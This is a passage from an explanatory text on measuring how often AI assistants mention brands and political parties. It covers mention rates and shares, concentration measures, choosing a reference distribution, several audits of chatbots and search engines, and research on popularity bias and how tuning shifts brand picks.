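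A refusal names no options, but it is still an answer, so it belongs in the denominator of the mention rate. If an assistant declines to discuss parties in 50 of 100 answers and names party A in 45 of the others, party A's mention rate is 45 percent, or 90 percent among the answers that engage with the question. Both figures are useful, but an audit that uses one for some assistants and the other for the rest will produce false differences between assistants.

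A blank answer caused by a technical fault differs from an answer that names no brand, because a user would probably just try again. In February, 136 of the 3,750 answers in the 50-brand study came back empty, all of them from GPT-5.2. Żatuchin first counted these as answers that named no brand and later treated them as missing. After the change, 204 questions had a brand that appeared in at least 80 percent of answers, up from 190. Answers can also stop too early. In September, about a tenth of GPT-5.2's answers reached the study's length limit, and some may have stopped in the middle of a list.

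The last step is to work out how uncertain the results are. Answers to the same prompt resemble one another, so 15 answers to one prompt contain much less information than single answers to 15 prompts. The usual solution is to resample whole prompts, a form of *bootstrap*. From 50 prompts, the software draws 50 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result using all their answers. It does this about 2,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the simplest kind of confidence interval.

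Deloitte's average mention rate over 50 questions about consulting was 75 percent, and resampling the questions gave an interval of 65 to 83 percent. Treating all 736 non-empty answers as independent would have given a much narrower interval of about 72 to 78 percent. But even the wider interval reflects only the kinds of question that the researcher wrote. Resampling cannot show whether small businesses ask different questions from the ones in the audit.

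### Shares and concentration

Suppose four parties stand in an election and an auditor collects 100 answers. Party A appears in 90 of them, B in 80, C in 30 and D in none.

| Party | Answers that name it | Mention rate | Mention share | Prominence-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90% | 45% | 61% |
| B | 80 | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| C | 30 | 30% | 15% | 9% |
| D | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Write *N* for the number of answers and *mᵢ* for the number that name option *i*. Then

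mention rate = mᵢ / N, mention share = mᵢ / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ).

A party's *mention share* is its fraction of all mentions. A receives 90 of the 200 mentions in the answers, so its share is 45 percent. A's rate is the chance that someone who asks once will hear of A, while its share also depends on how many other parties the answers name. If the assistant began to name all four parties every time, A's rate would rise to 100 percent, but its share would fall to 25 percent.

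A prominence-weighted share gives more credit to options named earlier. One common rule counts the first-named option as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on. If, in the example, 60 answers name A and then B, 20 name A and then C, 10 name A, B and C in that order, and 10 name only B, the weighted totals are 90 for A, 45 for B and 13.3 for C. These totals give the last column of the table. The weights are a convention, and readers may not give the second name half as much attention as the first. Weighting can also change which option ranks higher. In Żatuchin's study, Deloitte and McKinsey had nearly the same average mention rate (75 and 73 percent), but McKinsey's weighted score was 0.56 and Deloitte's was 0.33, because answers tended to name McKinsey earlier.

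Two further measures summarise how unequal a whole set of shares is. The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ² = 0.45² + 0.40² + 0.15² + 0² = 0.385.

The index would be 0.25 if the four parties had equal shares and 1 if one party had every mention. Some authors multiply it by 10,000. Its inverse, here 2.6, is the number of equally mentioned parties that would give the same index.

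The *Gini coefficient* adds up the differences between the shares of every pair of options and divides by the number of options:

G = (0.05 + 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.40 + 0.15) / 4 = 0.40.

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all four parties have equal shares and 0.75 when one party has every mention. These answers could not have reached 0.75, because each answer counts a party at most once and the average answer names two parties. The most unequal result possible is that A and B appear in every answer and C and D in none, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.50. A value of 0.40 is therefore 80% of the maximum for answers of this length, although it looks moderate on a scale from 0 to 1.

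The Gini coefficient also depends heavily on whether the auditor includes options that no answer names. Without D, which no answer names, it falls from 0.40 to 0.20, while the Herfindahl-Hirschman index stays at 0.385. The difference is larger in *Who Gets Named* (2026), which compares language models' answers with a list of 939 people, of whom the answers named 26. The Gini coefficient is 0.545 among those 26 and 0.987 over the full list. An audit that builds its list of options from the answers will leave out every option like D and make the assistant's mentions look more evenly spread than they are.

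None of these measures shows whether A gets too many mentions, which depends on a comparison with something outside the answers, such as votes.

### Żatuchin's audit of 50 brands

Żatuchin's study, one of the more thorough attempts to apply such measures, covers ten brands in each of five industries: business software, consulting, financial technology, online retail and health technology. In February 2026, Żatuchin asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro 50 questions per industry, five times each, through the companies' APIs, and repeated all 3,750 requests in September. Only sonar-pro searched the web.

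The study's "Category Inclusion Rate" is a brand's mention rate for one question. Its "Recommendation Share" is the average of those rates across all the questions in an industry, so it is neither a share of mentions nor a measure of recommendations.

The mean Gini coefficient of these averages in February was 0.30, ranging from 0.19 in business software to 0.42 in online retail. Without the comparison questions, most of which named brands, the mean was 0.33. Averaging over questions hides much of the inequality, so treatment is less even than these figures seem to suggest. For example, if 50 questions were divided equally among ten brands, and each brand appeared in every answer to its own five questions and in no other answer, each question would be as unequal as possible, but all ten averages would be the same and their Gini coefficient would be 0.

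In the real data, 1,433 of the 2,500 combinations of a brand and a question had a mention rate of zero, and 472 had a rate of at least 80 percent. For 204 of the 250 questions, at least one brand reached 80 percent. So the assistants mostly named the same few brands when someone repeated a question, but those brands changed from question to question. The figure of 0.30 therefore greatly understates how unequal mentions are for someone who asks a single question.

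The brands' averages hardly changed between the two dates. Their rank correlation was 0.994, where 1 would mean an identical order. Two halves of the February answers had a correlation of 0.995, so waiting half a year made almost no more difference than drawing another sample. But Żatuchin requested the same three models both times, so the result doesn't cover people whose assistant moved to a newer model in between. Results for single questions also changed more than the averages. Perplexity's system kept the same most-named brand for 74 percent of questions, GPT-5.2 for 86 percent and Gemini for 92 percent.

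To compare the three systems, Żatuchin checked whether they had the same most-named brand for a question. All three did for 57.2 percent of the questions in February and 60.8 percent in September, a difference that chance could explain. If each system had named its usual brands without regard to the question, they would have agreed on about 6 percent in February. GPT-5.2 and Gemini, which didn't search, agreed with each other on 74 percent of questions, and each agreed with Perplexity's system on about 64. This would fit the idea that models learn similar associations from similar training text, although the systems differ in other ways as well. Agreement on the first brand also leaves open how similar the rest of the lists were. (The first version of the paper reported 41.6 percent agreement from the same February answers, before the corrections to name matching and to the rules for picking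 each system's top brand.)

Żatuchin calls a question a "competitive vacuum" if none of the ten sampled brands appears in at least half of the answers. The underlying index is 1 minus the highest mention rate among those brands. For a question about consultants for an SAP software project, Deloitte had the highest rate, 45 percent, so the index was 0.55. In February, 19 questions, or 7.6 percent, met this definition, and the percentage was the same in September.

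The assistants usually did have clear favourites for these questions, but the researcher's list had left them out. A language model extracted every brand from the February answers, whether or not it was in the sample. For 15 of the 19 questions, a brand from outside the sample appeared in more than half of the answers. For example, every answer about fast grocery delivery named Instacart, and every answer about software for video consultations named Doxy.me.

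Żatuchin hand-picked the 50 brands, choosing large companies and adding some smaller ones from the Nordic and Baltic countries. A selection by size would have included fifteen others, so the concentration figures describe these brands and not their industries as a whole. The name matching is also provisional. Two language models judged all 300 mentions in a test sample to be correct and found that the software had missed only 4 of 282 in another, but Żatuchin's own check was unfinished. Żatuchin is also affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which develops tools for tracking brands in AI answers, and states that the company had no influence on the study. The detailed record of corrections, several of which overturned the paper's earlier findings, is some reassurance.

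### Brands that appear together

If an answer has room for only a few names, one brand may take another's place. Żatuchin looked for this with a measure called *co-mention asymmetry*. For brands A and B and a given question, it is

P(A | not B) − P(A | B),

the proportion of answers without B that name A, minus the proportion of answers with B that name A. A positive value means that A appears more often when B is absent, as one would expect if they competed for a place. A negative value means that they tend to appear together.

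In February, 1,769 combinations of a brand pair and a question had values below −0.10, and only 487 had values above 0.10. The length of the answers can produce this pattern even if the brands are unconnected, so the pattern doesn't establish that mentioning one brand makes a mention of another more likely.

In a simple example, each answer lists brands drawn at random from a set of ten that includes A and B. If half the answers list eight brands and half list two, 64 percent of the answers that list B also list A, compared with 36 percent of those that don't list B. The measure is −0.29, because an answer that lists B is probably long, and long answers list most of the brands. If every answer lists exactly two brands, A appears in 11 percent of the answers with B and 22 percent of those without it, and the measure is +0.11. The sign therefore depends on how much the answers vary in length.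 Length varies a great deal between models. In the audit of 50 buying questions, Mistral's typical answer was about six times as long as that of Perplexity's model, and Mistral's 15 answers to a question typically listed 31 brands between them, compared with 8 for Perplexity's.

Żatuchin therefore compared the real answers with shuffled ones. The shuffling moves brands between answers to the same question but keeps the number of brands in each answer and the number of answers that name each brand. Any pattern that remains comes from answer length and mention rates alone. The shuffled February data had about 0.19 positive values for every negative one, compared with 0.275 in the real data, so brands seemed to appear together in both. Answer length and mention rates can thus explain why joint mentions predominate, and the real answers had relatively more cases of brands appearing apart than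 the shuffled ones.

Of 450 ordered pairs, 31 appeared together more often than expected from the shuffled data, such as Adyen with Stripe, which both process payments. Another 12 appeared together less often, such as the accounting and consulting firm KPMG with the strategy consultancy BCG. The assistants may group similar companies, though Żatuchin didn't set out to test that. For 130 of the 250 questions, the constraints left nothing to shuffle, so the comparison uses only the other 120. Żatuchin also didn't test the effect of adding or removing a brand, so even a pair that clearly appears together less often than expected doesn't prove that one brand displaces the other.

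## Which reference distribution to compare with

In the four-party example, party A had 45 percent of all mentions, B had 40, C had 15 and D had none. A share of 45 percent would be low for a party that nine in ten voters support, and high for one that has just lost most of its seats. A mention share is skewed only relative to some other set of shares, the *reference distribution*, so changing the reference can change how skewed the same answers look.

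Suppose parties A, B, C and D won 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the votes at the last election, and received 50, 35, 10 and 5 percent of party mentions in the past month's news. The table shows how many percentage points each mention share is above or below three possible references.

| Party | Mention share | Against equal shares | Against votes | Against news coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | +20 | +5 | −5 |
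| B | 40% | +15 | +10 | +5 |
| C | 15% | −10 | −5 | +5 |
| D | 0% | −25 | −10 | −5 |
| Total variation distance | | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A gets more mentions than its share of votes would predict, but fewer than its share of news coverage would. The reverse is true for C. A's opponents and supporters could therefore each quote a correct figure from the same 100 answers as evidence that the assistant treats their side unfairly. B has a surplus and D a deficit with all three references, so the direction of those results doesn't depend on which one the auditor picks.

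### Measuring the distance

The last row of the table sums up each column in one number. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Write *sᵢ* for option *i*'s mention share and *qᵢ* for its share in the reference distribution. Then

TV = (|s₁ − q₁| + |s₂ − q₂| + … + |sₙ − qₙ|) / 2.

Compared with the vote shares, the distance is (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15. The formula divides by two to avoid double counting, since every surplus mention of one party is a missing mention of another. A distance of 0.15 means that 15 percent of the mentions would have to move, here from A and B to C and D, for the mention shares to equal the vote shares. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when all the mentions go to options whose reference share is zero.

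The distance alone doesn't show which options gain and which lose. The distance from votes would be 0.10 whether the mention shares were 50, 30, 20 and 0 or 30, 30, 20 and 20. But option D would get no mentions in the first case and twice its share of the votes in the second. Audits should therefore report the difference for each option along with the distance.

Another common measure is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. From the reference to the mentions, it is

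KL = q₁ ln(q₁ / s₁) + q₂ ln(q₂ / s₂) + … + qₙ ln(qₙ / sₙ).

Roughly, the divergence measures how surprised someone would be, on average, if they expected options to turn up in the proportions *s* but the actual proportions were *q*. With votes as the reference, D contributes 0.10 × ln(0.10 / 0). The ratio grows without limit as D's mention share approaches zero, so the whole divergence is infinite. It would also be infinite if D had won only one vote in a thousand. If an assistant never names an option with a positive reference share, the measure can't distinguish slightly incomplete answers from hopeless ones.

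Swapping *s* and *q* in the formula removes the infinity and gives 0.12 in the example. But D's own term in the sum is then zero, which is a drawback in an audit of omissions.

Another remedy is to add a small amount to every party's count. This is partly justified because a party missing from 100 answers may still have a true mention rate of up to about 3 percent. But the result depends heavily on the amount added, which is arbitrary. Adding half a mention to each party makes the original divergence 0.30, while adding a twentieth of a mention makes it 0.52. The total variation distance is 0.15 either way, so it is the safer measure when some options never appear.

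### What each reference assumes

A reference distribution can be a standard, meaning the shares of mentions that good advice would produce, or a prediction, meaning the shares to expect from an assistant that only passes on what it finds. The two are easy to confuse because a ten-point gap looks the same in both cases. No distance measure can settle which standard is fair, but an auditor can check the assumptions behind each one.

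Someone who asks which parties are standing has no reason to want A's name more than D's, so *equal shares* fit that question well. They also protect small and new parties. But the target depends on how the auditor draws up the list. If D split into two parties, every party's target would fall from 25 to 20 percent, and A's surplus would rise from 20 to 25 points even if the answers stayed the same. Among hundreds of accounting programs, equal shares would also set the same target for a program that barely works as for the best one.

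*Past votes or sales* give each option a share of mentions in proportion to how many people have already chosen it. Election results are public, so nobody can accuse the auditor of inventing them. But they may be years old, and any mention of a party that didn't stand last time counts as a surplus. In May 2026 the anti-immigration party Reform UK went from six seats to 41 on Suffolk County Council in England, as de Quay and Sethi report. An auditor who used the outgoing council as the reference shortly before the election would have set the party's target at six seats' worth of mentions. Sales have the further problem that they partly reflect advertising and shelf space. Buyers who ask for advice may also be the ones the best-seller doesn't suit.

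*Current polls* would probably have caught much of the change in Suffolk. But their sampling error of a few points is as large as many of the gaps that auditors hope to detect. Pollsters also tend to group the smallest parties as "others", so the parties most at risk of omission may have no target of their own. Few product markets have anything like a poll.

*News coverage* is a reasonable prediction of how much attention an assistant will give each party. Models learn from news articles and often retrieve them, so an assistant that added nothing of its own should roughly match the coverage. Using news coverage as a standard is circular, because the coverage may itself be skewed and an assistant that copied it would get a perfect score.

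There is evidence that this happens in practice. Damião, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-National Evidence of Disproportionate Media Visibility for the Radical Right*, collected 21,528 news items about the 2024 European Parliament election from popular outlets in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal. They recorded which parties and politicians appeared in the headlines and web addresses; about half named at least one. The radical right received more attention than was proportionate to its 2019 seats, projected seats or eventual results, particularly in Austria, Germany and Ireland. The imbalance grew in the last weeks of the campaign. No radical-right party was in government in any of the five countries, so holding office doesn't explain the attention.

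Calling the news skewed also requires a reference distribution. An editor could reply that a rising party is more newsworthy than its current seats suggest. Agreement between an assistant and the news doesn't settle whether the news is skewed.

*Search interest*, or how often people look up each option, seems closer to what the public wants to know. But people also look up a party because of a scandal, or a phone because its battery catches fire. Search interest can also be circular. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) describes how a party's pages may rank highly in search engines because many people visit them, or the reverse. As more people turn to assistants for information, the names that assistants supply could similarly both reflect and increase public interest.

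The reference closest to the purpose of advice is *suitability for the person asking*. Of the twenty accounting programs in the earlier example, eight met the shop owner's needs, so those eight would each have a target of 12.5 percent and the other twelve a target of zero. In the four-party example, suppose all 100 questions came from voters whose stated views matched C and D equally well and A and B not at all. The reference would be 0, 0, 50 and 50, and the distance would rise to 0.85.

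However, somebody has to decide which options suit whom, and reasonable people will disagree about this more than about election results. A target of zero mentions for unsuitable options is too strict in some cases, since a warning that a famous program is beyond someone's budget can be useful. Because the target changes from person to person, the auditor also has to calculate the distance for each kind of person before averaging. Suppose party A suits only half the voters, party B suits only the other half, and the assistant names B to the first half and A to the second. The pooled shares would match the target perfectly, at 50% each, even though every voter heard about the wrong party.

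The user's question often narrows the choice of reference distribution. Equal shares are a natural reference for "Which parties are standing?", poll shares for "Who is going to win?", and how well each party matches the user's views for "Which party fits my views?" An audit that pools mentions across such questions and compares them with a single reference will find gaps that mean little.

### Targets that no assistant can reach

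Some references are out of reach for arithmetical reasons. If every answer names three of the four parties once each, 100 answers contain 300 mentions. No party can have more than 100 of them, so no share can exceed a third. A's 40 percent of the vote is then an impossible target. In general, an option with reference share *q* needs a mention rate of

mention rate = q × (average number of options named per answer).

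When each answer names two options, the assistant has to name A in 80 percent of answers for A's share of mentions to match its share of the votes. With three options per answer, the required rate is 120 percent, which is impossible. Even if the assistant names A every time, A's share of mentions is nearly seven points too low, and the distance is at least about 0.07.

Because of this limit, an assistant can score better by never naming a party than by naming every party in every answer. If the assistant named all four parties in every answer, each would have 25 percent of the mentions, and the distance from votes would be 0.20. The original answers never name D, and their distance from votes is 0.15.

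Vote shares make more sense as a reference for prominence than for mentions, because an answer can name all four parties and still give them 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of its words. The mention rate is a better guide to whether any party has been left out. An auditor who does compare mention shares with votes should at least report the smallest distance between them that answers of that length could achieve.

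### An audit of the 2024 European election

The search-engine study by Damião and colleagues, published in March 2026, is unusual in comparing the same mentions with several references. In the days before the European Parliament election of June 2024, the team used automated browsers in the same five countries to enter six neutral queries, such as "european parliament parties", into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. They also asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, in each country's main language, what the European Parliament parties were, which was best, who was going to win and whom to vote for.

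The team counted mentions of parties, politicians and political groups in the headlines and web addresses on 1,455 pages of search results, and in the full text of 128 chatbot answers. They sorted the mentions into five political families and compared each family's share with the seats it won in 2019, the seats projected for it from polls a few days before the vote, and the news items from their other study. The table gives the percentage shares implied by the published gaps.

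| Political family | Google | ChatGPT | Copilot | News | Polls | 2019 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical right | 48 | 33 | 23 | 31 | 23 | 16 |
| Mainstream right | 27 | 29 | 28 | 38 | 41 | 39 |
| Greens | 6 | 19 | 26 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Mainstream left | 7 | 14 | 20 | 17 | 18 | 21 |
| Radical left | 12 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 12 |

Google has the largest surplus for the radical right among the three systems in the table. The study's main text reports a surplus of 30 percentage points against polls, 32 against the 2019 results and 17 against news coverage. The supplementary tables, the source of the shares above, give 24.5 points against polls. The other three search engines in the study had surpluses at least as large as Google's, and Yahoo's was the largest.

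Whether Google's surplus is statistically significant depends on the test. It is significant against all three references in the simpler test, which treats every search result as a separate piece of evidence. But the team points out that browsers entering the same query at the same moment get nearly the same page, so they also ran a test with the query as the unit of analysis. Google's surplus was about as large in that test (15 to 30 points) but no longer significant. The surpluses for DuckDuckGo and Yahoo remained significant against every reference, so the finding about search engines in general is more secure than the one about Google.

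ChatGPT's radical-right share was 10 points above polls and 17 above the 2019 seats, but only 2 above news coverage. The gap with polls can be split into two parts:

ChatGPT − polls = (ChatGPT − news) + (news − polls) = 2.3 + 7.7 = 10.0 points.

Most of the surplus was therefore already in the news. For Google the same sum is 16.8 + 7.7, so Google's results went far beyond the news. This arithmetic doesn't prove that ChatGPT got its surplus from news articles, but it shows why an auditor would have found ChatGPT unbiased when comparing it only with the news, and biased when comparing it only with the 2019 seats.

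Copilot's results change sign depending on the reference distribution, as A's did in the invented example. Its radical-right share was 8 points below the share in news coverage, level with the share in polls and 7 points above the share of 2019 seats.

There is much less evidence on chatbots than on search engines. The 128 answers are divided between two chatbots and five countries, and fewer than half of ChatGPT's answers named a relevant party or politician, so its shares are based on fewer than 60 answers. Its 10-point surplus against polls was not statistically significant in either test, and its 17-point surplus against the 2019 seats was significant only in the simpler test. The clearest surplus for both chatbots was for the Greens, at 10 to 18 points above news and polls, but this is also uncertain because there were so few questions.

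The models are also older than the GPT-5 versions in the brand audits of 2026. The main text names ChatGPT-4o, but the table of set-ups lists ChatGPT-3.5 and dates part of the collection to June 2025, a year after the vote. The team didn't measure tone, so a warning about a party counts the same as praise. They counted only parties that already had seats in the 2019–2024 parliament, so the audit couldn't detect how the systems treated newcomers.

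The counting method also makes ChatGPT's surplus hard to interpret. The team counted names anywhere in the chatbots' answers, but only in the headlines and web addresses of news stories. A headline has room for only one or two names and an answer can list many, so mentions would probably be more even in the answers than in the headlines, whatever the model's leanings.

The other feature is how the political groups are sorted into families. The parliament had seven groups: two in the radical right, two in the mainstream right and one in each of the other families. An answer that listed every group once would therefore give the families 29, 29, 14, 14 and 14 percent of mentions, in the order of the table, with the radical right first. ChatGPT's shares are closer to this pattern than to any of the team's references. The distance is 0.10, compared with 0.13 for news, 0.21 for polls and 0.24 for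 the 2019 seats.

A good part of ChatGPT's apparent favour towards the radical right, and some of its favour towards the Greens, could come from answers that listed the groups one by one. That wouldn't explain the result for the radical left, which had 4 percent of ChatGPT's mentions and 3 percent of Copilot's. Its share was below every reference for both chatbots, though the shortfall was not statistically significant against news, polls and past seats. For the radical right, by contrast, the direction of the difference depends on the reference chosen.

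Damião and colleagues repeated the exercise before the US presidential election of November 2024. Each of the two parties has about half the votes, so it matters little whether mentions are compared with equal shares, polls or past results. Republicans' share of party mentions on Google was 1 percentage point above an equal share and about 4 points above both polls and the 2020 result.

The references differed much more for political issues. The team compared the issues named in 77 chatbot answers about the American election with news coverage and with surveys asking voters what mattered to them. Issues that matter slightly more to Republicans, such as the economy and taxes, had a share in ChatGPT's answers that was 24 points lower than in the news, but only 8 points lower than in the surveys.

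### Even attention in Norway

Stefan Geiß of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology compared chatbots, search engines and news websites during Norway's 2025 election campaign. When users asked conventional questions, the three sources emphasised much the same issues and candidates, but they differed on parties. Chatbots gave roughly similar attention to all the major parties, while the news media concentrated on the large ones.

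The chatbots did well and the news media did badly when judged against equal shares among the major parties. The same chatbots mentioned the smaller major parties too often when judged against vote shares. In the four-party example, an assistant that named every party equally often would have a distance of 0 from equal shares, 0.20 from votes and 0.35 from news coverage. None of these numbers is more correct than the others. The choice of which parties count as major also matters, because an assistant can treat those parties equally and never mention the rest.

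In both the Norwegian study and the European audit, chatbots spread their attention more evenly than journalists did. In the European audit, ChatGPT's shares were somewhat more even overall than the news shares, with a distance of 0.22 from equal shares compared with 0.29 for the news, although its treatment of the radical right was close to that of the news. The studies differ in almost everything else, including the year, the models and whether they compared parties or families of parties. The Norwegian result is probably the better guide to current assistants because it is more recent, though it comes from a single country.

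Geiß also found that the evenness disappeared when users supplied personal information, such as their occupation or ideology. The chatbots then shifted to issues and parties specific to the query. This would look like a new skew when compared with equal shares or votes, but it might be an improvement in suitability if the parties mentioned fit the person. Determining that requires a separate judgement of fit in addition to a mention count. In a small survey that accompanied the study, few voters used chatbots, and those who did mostly asked conventional questions.

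### The claim about Reform UK

A claim that an option is mentioned too often is hard to assess when nobody states the reference, as happened around the British local elections of May 2026. Peec AI, a firm that analyses AI search, had put 5,000 prompts about British politics to systems including ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, repeatedly over several weeks. Its expert Malte Landwehr said that Reform UK was "showing up significantly more than you would expect", according to Sylhet Mirror's *AI platforms reference Nigel Farage more than other leaders* (2026). The article doesn't say how often one would expect the party to appear, or what that expectation would be based on.

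The two percentages in the report don't provide the missing comparison. Reform UK appeared in 88 percent of Google's AI Overviews, and Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister, appeared in 11 percent of ChatGPT's answers. These figures can't establish the large imbalance they suggest, because one is for a party and the other for a person, and they come from different systems. Labour as a party might have appeared in more than 88 percent of the Overviews or in far fewer.

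RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter on misinformation from an Australian university, repeats both figures but adds that it is unclear how far they reflect the news coverage that Reform UK already receives. It also supplies a possible reference, since the party won roughly 28 percent of the 5,000 council seats at stake in England. Setting 88 against 28 would be a mistake, however, because 88 percent is a mention rate and 28 percent is a share. To convert the rate into a share, one has to divide it by the average number of parties that an Overview names:

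| Parties named per Overview | Reform UK's mention share | Compared with 28% of seats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | far above |
| 3 | 29% | about equal |
| 5 | 18% | well below |

The report doesn't include this number, so the 88 percent could be a large surplus, a close match or a large deficit, even if seats are the reference. Also, nobody knew the seat results when the firm ran its prompts. Google replied that "being mentioned in an AI Overview is not an indication of bias". That is true of any single mention, but a pattern across thousands of answers could be evidence of bias if someone compared it with a stated reference.

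Peec AI may still be right. Reform UK's leader, Nigel Farage, came up more often than Starmer on several systems, though a prime minister would ordinarily get more attention than other party leaders. To test the claim, the firm would need to publish every party's mention rate on the same system and compare the parties' shares with, for example, polls from the weeks when it ran the prompts.

The comparison should also go subject by subject. Reform UK's visibility rose in answers about immigration and council tax, while Labour's was higher in answers about the health service. The overall figure therefore depends on how many of the 5,000 prompts dealt with each subject. National polls don't vary with the subject of the prompt, so part of any gap with them would come from the firm's choice of questions. Comparing with news coverage of each subject would account for that choice, but would bring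 back the problem that journalists may have given Reform UK too much attention.

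## Why well-known options are named more often

Comparing mentions with votes, sales or news coverage can show that an assistant favours certain options, but not why. Suppose an assistant names a famous accounting program in 80 percent of its answers to shop owners and a little-known one in 10 percent, although both meet the owners' needs. The famous program may be famous because it is better, in which case naming it more often is good advice.

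If the two programs are equally good and suitable, the gap is a *popularity bias*, a tendency to name options more often the better known they are, beyond what merit or fit explains. *Familiarity bias* is the narrower tendency to favor a name the model knows over one it doesn't when the descriptions are the same. An assistant could have one without the other. For example, it might treat every program it has heard of alike, however famous, but rank a program launched last month below all of them.

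Researchers can use quiz questions to separate either bias from a justified preference, because only one answer is right, however well known the others are. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave several commercial models 874 multiple-choice questions and varied only how well known the wrong answers were, judged by Wikipedia page views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 65.1 percent right when the wrong answers were chosen at random, 58.7 percent when they were all better known than the right one, and 67.3 percent when they were all less known. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 62.8 to 55.4 percent when the wrong answers were better known.

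Some small open models lost no accuracy, perhaps because a very famous wrong answer can be easy to rule out. The study also reports very strong correlations between picking popular answers and being wrong, but these largely result from its design, because if every wrong answer is better known than the right one, every mistake is a choice of something better known. The drop of six or seven points in accuracy is better evidence, and it suggests a real but modest bias towards famous names. The bias may be stronger in shopping advice, where there is usually no single right answer to counter it.

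### How often a name occurs in training text

The main proposed cause is that models recall a name more easily the more often it appeared in their training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned the subjects of a factual question and its answer. They found correlational and causal evidence that models answer more accurately when there are more of these documents. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen and colleagues predicted what a model would remember about a subject from the subject's popularity, which they used as a stand-in for how much the web discusses it.

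*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds that the most capable models stored the least popular fifth of facts almost as often as the most popular fifth, but had more trouble recalling them. For these models, the finding challenges researchers' main early explanation, that models had no room to store rare facts. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled 24 percent of the facts about little-known subjects and 39 percent of those about well-known ones. The facts it did give were about equally reliable (76 and 79 percent correct), so obscurity led mainly to omissions rather than errors. Llama 4 Scout didn't show this gap in recall, as it recalled only 6 to 8 percent of facts whatever the subject's popularity.

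The difference between storing and recalling matters for advice, because a model may know of a suitable option and still not name it. Malthouse and colleagues tested this with two large brands that no model had named in response to a plain request, Craftsman drills and L.L.Bean hiking jackets. When the prompts described the kind of person each brand tries to serve, Craftsman appeared in 35 percent of lists and L.L.Bean in 5 percent. When the prompts borrowed language from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81 and 89 percent. The models clearly had both names stored, but a customer would hardly phrase a question that way. (These are two hand-picked brands, so the percentages say little about omitted brands in general.)

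A model may also recognise a name without knowing much about the subject. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that as a subject becomes more prominent, models' recognition of its name grows much more than their knowledge of particular facts about it, such as the year an organisation was founded. A moderately known accounting program could therefore be at a disadvantage if a model recalls its name but doesn't know that it handles online sales.

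Companies rarely publish their models' training text, so until recently nobody could compare a modern model's preferences with how often names appeared in that text. The developers of OLMo, a family of open models, do publish it. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often the names of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in all 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They then repeatedly asked two OLMo models which of two names was more popular, and used the answers to rank the names. The correlation between ranking and counts was 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger one. For products alone, it was 0.65 and 0.72.

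The figures look stronger than they are because the team picked the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent names of each kind from a larger sample, and those two groups are easy to tell apart. The correlation was about 0.5 within the frequent group and about 0.3 within the rare group. The word "explains" in the title is also too strong. People write more about famous things, so the counts are hard to separate from fame, and the published correlations can't show which of the two the models' judgements follow more closely. The models were also asked what is popular, which is a different question from what to buy.

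### What tuning changes

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) covered 102 models and 42 kinds of product and service, and found that models often name one brand but pick another. They usually say Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one and then to pick. The most common brand changed in this way in 26 of the 42 categories, for example from Chrome to Firefox, from Google to DuckDuckGo and from Walmart to Aldi. The brand a model gave when asked simply to name one made up 89 percent of its answers to that question, but only 31 percent of its final picks.

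To find where the change comes from, Parikh examined three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The association with advice already existed after the first stage, in which a model learns to continue text. One of these first-stage copies continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 tries, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20. The picks mostly stayed the same after training on example answers. The next stage, direct preference optimization, used pairs of answers to teach the model which was better. After this stage, the probability of picking the newly favoured brand rather than the market leader was 11 to 24 percentage points higher.

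Those pairs hardly mention the brands. In 260,000 pairs used for OLMo, the better answer recommended one of the newly favoured brands only three times. Parikh suspects that models pick up general preferences from the model that judged the answers. In the one case with a single judge, GPT-4o, tuning moved picks towards GPT-4o's favourites by 8 points, with an interval of 2 to 14. The cause of the shift is less certain than the shift itself, because all three models share much of their training recipe, and in one of them the brands it actually wrote changed only at a later stage.

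Tuning seems to make models name the market leader less often without spreading their recommendations much more widely. When models were only asked to name a brand, the most common one made up 76 percent of answers, and with the other questions the most common brand still made up 60 to 69 percent. Models from different companies also tended to switch to the same new favourite.

The leading brand also keeps most of its mentions. Before picking, a model listed about four brands, and its default brand was on that list 83 percent of the time. Nike would therefore do well in an audit that counts mentions, even though Brooks had overtaken it in final picks. Parikh's questions don't test Żatuchin's suggestion that tuning evens out the lists.

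### An audit of 1,176 brands

In October 2026 Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, measured how mentions rise with popularity across a large number of brands. They turned phrases that Italians type into Google into 80 questions, 20 each on insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. One asked which liability insurance to choose for a motorbike. None contained a brand name. They put every question to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar through the API, ten times with web search and ten times without. They also repeated everything with each of three short descriptions of a buyer placed before the question, for a total of

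80 questions × 4 buyer conditions × 2 search settings × 10 repeats × 3 systems = 19,200 answers.

The answers yielded 1,176 brands. For nearly all of them, the team knew how often people in Italy search for the name on Google each month. It fitted a straight line,

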